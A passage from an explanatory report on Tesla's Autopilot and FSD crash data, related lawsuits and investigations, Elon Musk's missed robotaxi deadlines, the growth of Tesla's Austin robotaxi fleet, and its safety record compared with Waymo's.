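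None of this proves that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous. It might prevent more crashes than it causes, even if better driver monitoring would have saved some of the people who died. Even if Tesla's averages were sound, they would not refute NHTSA's finding that attentive drivers could have avoided many of the crashes.

### The dispute over crash reports

Better public data could settle some of these questions. The 2021 reporting rule covers crashes that hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow, if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek acknowledges that Teslas probably drive more miles with such systems than any other make, so the total alone doesn't show that Tesla's are worse.

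Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9% of its crash reports, along with the software version. The company says disclosure would harm it financially. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports crashes.

By October 2026 Electrek had matched nine redacted reports to fatal crashes that local news outlets had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In November *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla's secrecy, but its method of comparing times, places and vehicles is a sound way to show that a system was on, though not that it caused the crash.

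In two of the nine crashes, in Lake Mary, Florida, and Mesa, Arizona, other vehicles rear-ended Teslas that were stationary in live freeway lanes, killing both Tesla drivers. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted why the cars were stationary. They may have braked unnecessarily, or they may have stopped because their drivers were no longer responding to warnings, in which case the safety procedure itself left the drivers in danger. Only Tesla's unredacted data could show which explanation is right.

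### Key Largo, California and Katy

Crash data also became an issue in a lawsuit over a collision in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. Kushner (2026) recounts in *Paint It Black* that a Tesla on Autopilot ran through an intersection, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had pulled over to look at the stars. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla partly liable and ordered it to pay about $243 million.

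The jury assigned Tesla a share of the blame even though the company had a serious defense. Tesla said the driver was holding down the accelerator to maintain 60 mph in a 45 mph zone, and that the car had warned him it would not brake while he did so. The driver testified that he knew he was responsible for driving. The verdict is consistent with the NTSB's view that a driver's carelessness and a car's design can both contribute to a crash.

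Tesla had initially failed to produce some of the crash data, and the plaintiffs had to recover it themselves. The Spokesman-Review reported that Judge Beth Bloom ordered the company to pay their costs but did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional. Tesla asked her to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and said it would appeal.

In April 2024 NHTSA wrote that the name Autopilot might lead drivers to trust the system too much. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla had marketed Autopilot and Full Self-Driving misleadingly.

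The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that a driver overrode FSD before a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 that had at first looked like a clear failure of the software. Michael Butler's Model 3 went straight on where the road ended at a junction and smashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. Butler told police that FSD had been on. The report confirms that he had engaged it but adds that he pressed the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

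Shepardson (2026) observed in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that the preliminary findings support Tesla's account. The findings also show why the meaning of "engaged" in a crash report matters. Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy. Avila's family is suing both Butler and Tesla, according to KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026).

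The NTSB has not announced a probable cause, and the pedal data do not explain why Butler accelerated. In early December 2026 NHTSA rejected a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over an alleged electronic fault that made them accelerate on their own. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that the agency found no evidence that such a fault had caused the incidents it reviewed. NHTSA opened a separate investigation of the Katy crash.

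## How has Higgins covered Musk's robotaxi promises, and what has Tesla delivered?

Higgins has covered Musk's robotaxi plans and interviewed Tesla's rivals. In April 2024 he explained on a Journal podcast what advantage Tesla claimed in robotaxis and why investors had doubts. In 2025 he interviewed Aicha Evans, the chief executive of Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, and Sachin Kansal, an executive at Uber. Tesla now runs driverless taxis in several cities, but they arrived years later and in far smaller numbers than Musk promised.

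### What Higgins asks of a robotaxi company

The best guide to Higgins's standards is his March 2025 column "I Hitched a Ride in San Francisco's Newest Robotaxi", for which he rode through the city with Aicha Evans, the CEO of Zoox. George Washington University's *Zoox CEO Aicha Evans on Scaling Autonomous Taxis* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Higgins wrote that Zoox had needed its "showman days", as startups often do, but then "had to evolve into an organization with processes and plans". Evans told him that starting something big takes audacity, and that the next question is "Can you manage through the phases?" The column also covers her attention to safety procedures and maintenance, which had brought Zoox close to opening its service.

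Higgins takes a mixed view of showmanship here, much as he did in his earlier comments on Musk's salesmanship and broken promises. A robotaxi company may need a showman to raise money, but once it carries passengers, it also needs enough cars, short waits and a plan for when a car gets stuck.

Interviews with executives are limited evidence. Evans had reason to stress careful preparation, because Zoox had spent years testing and had yet to open. A ride with the chief executive shows little about how often the cars crash. The Journal re-released its podcast interview with her after Tesla's Austin launch. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Encore*, Higgins and his co-host, Christopher Mims, added a segment on how robotaxis might win new customers, such as parents.

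A more pointed Wall Street Journal article, *Elon Musk Plays a Familiar Song* (2024), may not be by Higgins. It covers the October 2024 event where Musk unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, and said Tesla would deploy fully self-driving cars in Texas and California the next year. No author is named in a library record of the article or in the reading list for the Journal's podcast episode *Driverless*, which Higgins did not host.

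### Three promises and their deadlines

Musk made his best-known robotaxi forecast at Tesla's headquarters in April 2019. He planned to start turning Tesla's electric cars into self-driving taxis the following year, according to *Tesla CEO Plans to Hand the Car Keys to Robots Next Year*, a news report carried by Safe Home Alabama. Some specialists feared that he was neglecting public safety to raise the share price and sell cars. *Any day now* (2020), a Pushing Pixels blog post, quotes him as expecting a million robotaxis in "a year, maybe a year three months".

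Musk made two more promises on calls with investors in 2025, one in January and one in July. *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June* (Mathews, 2025) reports the first. *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (Insurance Journal, 2026), a full reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports the second.

| Promise | Musk's words | Deadline | What Tesla had by then |
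|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | "we'll have over a million robo-taxis on the road" | April to July 2020 | No robotaxis |
| January 2025 | "unsupervised, no one in the car, full self-driving in Austin in June" | June 2025 | About a dozen cars in part of Austin, with safety monitors |
| July 2025 | "autonomous ride-hailing in about half the population of the US" | End of 2025 | A service in Austin, with safety monitors on nearly every mile |

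Tesla also offered rides in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, but with human drivers. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) explains that Tesla had not applied for the permits it needed to run driverless cars in California.

Tesla met the June 2025 date but not the most important condition, that the cars run without a monitor on board. It began offering rides without one on 22 January 2026, about seven months late. Musk's 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis was much further off. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* gives a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 in December 2026. A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in the $1 trillion pay package that shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025.

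Musk qualified the July forecast with "probably". Three months later, he said Tesla would have "500 or more" cars in the Austin area by the end of 2025. According to Insurance Journal, Tesla had only 59 cars in its whole robotaxi fleet in June 2026, across three Texas cities. Tesla had not disclosed the size of its fleet until new regulations made the number public that May.

Musk has also missed his target for cars that customers own. In January 2025 he hoped that owners could add their Teslas to the robotaxi fleet in 2026, much as people rent out their homes on Airbnb. In October 2026 Tesla said unsupervised FSD would reach customers' cars in the middle of 2027. Dow (2026) observed in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the usual answer to when it would arrive had been the end of the following year. Tesla also said it was trying to deliver the first Cybercabs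 to customers by the end of 2026. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owner could not drive it while waiting for the software.

Tesla admitted in 2026 that Hardware 3, the computer in many of its older cars, cannot run FSD unsupervised. This undermines the 2019 plan in a way that a missed deadline does not, because Musk had presented self-driving mainly as a software problem, which would mean that an update could turn a car already on the road into a robotaxi.

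### From one car to more than a thousand

The Austin service opened on 22 June 2025 to a hand-picked group of riders, many of them Tesla enthusiasts. Rides cost $4.20, and a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of every car. Fortune (2025) reported that a screen at Tesla's command centre showed 112 rides and 499 miles for the first day, which works out to about four and a half miles a ride.

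Riders soon filmed the robotaxis making mistakes. Musk Watch lists cars that sped, ran over kerbs and braked for a floating shopping bag. In one video, a monitor pressed a button to stop the car moments before it would have hit a reversing delivery truck. Three weeks after the launch, a robotaxi failed to detect an approaching train at a railway crossing, and the monitor had to stop it. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, still called the ride almost perfect. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, reports that Tegtmeyer wanted Tesla to add more cars, because waits had grown to 20 minutes with only ten or so on the road.

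Monitors prevent crashes that would otherwise appear in the safety record, so the number of crashes in monitored cars is a poor guide to how the software would perform alone.

Tesla removed the monitors slowly. At first it ran one car at a time without a monitor, in a small part of its Austin service area, according to Electrek. It expanded to Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to SiliconSnark's *Deep Dive* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Waymo Already Won* (Wellborn, 2026), a personal newsletter, says Tesla took monitors out of more cars in June. Even then, only about 20 unsupervised cars covered 245 square miles of Austin, or about one for every 12 square miles. TechDefused's *Elon Musk promised robotaxis for half the US by year end* says waits were longer than the rides.

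The fleet has since grown quickly, and its more than 1,300 cars in December are over 20 times as many as in June. Most are in Texas and Florida, which place fewer restrictions on driverless vehicles than most states. Tesla has extended the Austin service area to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. The Cybercab so far runs only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to bring it to Miami on 10 December.

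A robotaxi service can cover a large area and still be of little use to riders. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had 34 cars to cover its Houston service area when it enlarged the area in October. In *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, Lambert (2026) reported that a Cybercab passenger in Austin said in September that a 10-minute trip had taken 70 minutes because the car could not use highways. Problems like these bear on Evans's question of whether a company can manage the later phases.

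NHTSA is also investigating whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. In *robotaxis*, a series of opinionated posts on the site Techdirt, Bode writes that Zoox won approval through the agency's exemption process, but Tesla did not take part.

### What "notable" leaves out

Tesla uses mileage to make its case for the service. In July 2026, its head of AI told investors that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Tesla announced a million unsupervised miles on 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

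The software has clearly improved. Elias Martinez, one of the earliest testers of FSD, told Hetzner in July 2025 that it had "come a long way" in four years, but he thought it was nowhere near ready to drive empty cars. Martinez hosts a project in which volunteers log their drives. They recorded a critical disengagement, in which the driver had to take over for safety, about every 340 miles. At that rate, 380,000 miles would include more than 1,100 critical disengagements. The robotaxis must have been doing much better than that a year later, even allowing for easier routes and help from remote staff.

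But "notable" is vague. In its FSD statistics, Tesla compares "major" collisions, which it ties to crashes that set off airbags or other restraints. If "notable" means something similar, Tesla could leave out a scrape with a parked car or a low-speed bump.

Carmakers must report a wider range of crashes to NHTSA. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) found that Tesla had reported 14 involving its robotaxis by February 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 by the end of September, 24 of them in cars without a monitor. Cars without a monitor crashed three times a month from May to July, so they had crashed at least six times before Tesla spoke of "zero notable incidents".

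Tesla's driverless crashes rose to nine in August and six in September, but its driverless mileage rose faster. The cars had covered about 380,000 miles by late July and nearly 2 million by the end of September. On those figures, they went from roughly one reported crash per 42,000 miles to one per 108,000. Luck could explain part of that change because there were so few crashes, but the figures do not support Motorhead's argument that the rise in crashes shows the robotaxis are becoming less safe.

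These rates also don't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver. As with Autopilot, a fair comparison would need the rate at which human drivers have crashes of the same severity on the same kinds of streets.

Tesla released its first robotaxi safety report in October. According to a machine-written brief, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), Tesla said its fleet had driven 4.99 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles) without an injury or an airbag going off. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance.

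The claim of no injuries is hard to reconcile with the federal reports, in which Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. Tesla may have counted differently, or the brief may have left out a qualification. One injury crash would still be a good result if it is fair to estimate that human drivers would have had nine. Tesla's service closed between midnight and 6 a.m., so an estimate that included crashes from those hours would make the robotaxis look safer by comparison than they were.

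Someone outside an "unsupervised" car may still take control of it. Motorhead identified five robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving at the time.

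Remote driving does not by itself disqualify a car from Level 4. But when the software fails, a person sometimes has to steer through a video link, which brings its own risks. Outsiders could not have learned this from Tesla's early reports. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company had withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as "confidential business information". At least some of the descriptions were public by November.

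On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari could not tell whether that included miles with monitors. If all of them were driverless, the fleet would have had to average more than a million a week since mid-October, when its driverless total was 3.1 million. That is about twice its best week up to then, though the fleet was growing fast and may have done it.

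### Waymo's route and Tesla's

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, designed its cars from the start to drive without a human. It maps an area in detail, tests its cars there and then opens a driverless service. In Austin, it tested for six months with safety drivers and another six without them before opening to the public, according to Electrek. Its public service there has never needed a safety monitor.

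Tesla sells driver assistance to the public and tries to improve it until it no longer needs the driver. This could let the company expand faster, because it already builds cars in large numbers and does without lidar and detailed maps. But the software can seem finished long before it is. A system that makes one serious mistake in several thousand miles feels excellent to a driver who can correct it, but a fleet of driverless taxis would make that mistake every day. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Waymo called the step from driver assistance to full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in saying so, but Tesla still needed monitors long after its robotaxi launch, which gives the argument some support.

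Tesla's and Waymo's services have become more alike in practice. Tesla's robotaxis stay within set areas and get help from remote operators. Electrek pointed out that Musk had criticised Waymo for such limits, saying they made its approach impossible to scale.

Musk claimed victory over Waymo in October 2026, writing that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, explains that Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in its latest and best week, while Waymo's figure of 406,000 was a weekly average from April to June. Nationwide, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week that quarter, seven times Tesla's record of 558,000. But Tesla was catching up fast, with its Austin mileage up 30% in one week.

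Waymo also has far more evidence about safety. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, almost 90 times the distance in Tesla's October report. In November, Fortune reported Waymo's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In an earlier edition of Waymo's safety data, its cars had five injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 66 for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 57 compared with an expected 102.

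These are the company's own comparisons, and not everyone accepts them. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative wrote in early 2026 that "we don't yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026). Waymo does publish its crash data by city, so outside researchers can check its calculations and question its choice of benchmark.

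Despite their experience, Waymo's cars still mishandle some situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car had crashed. It then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.
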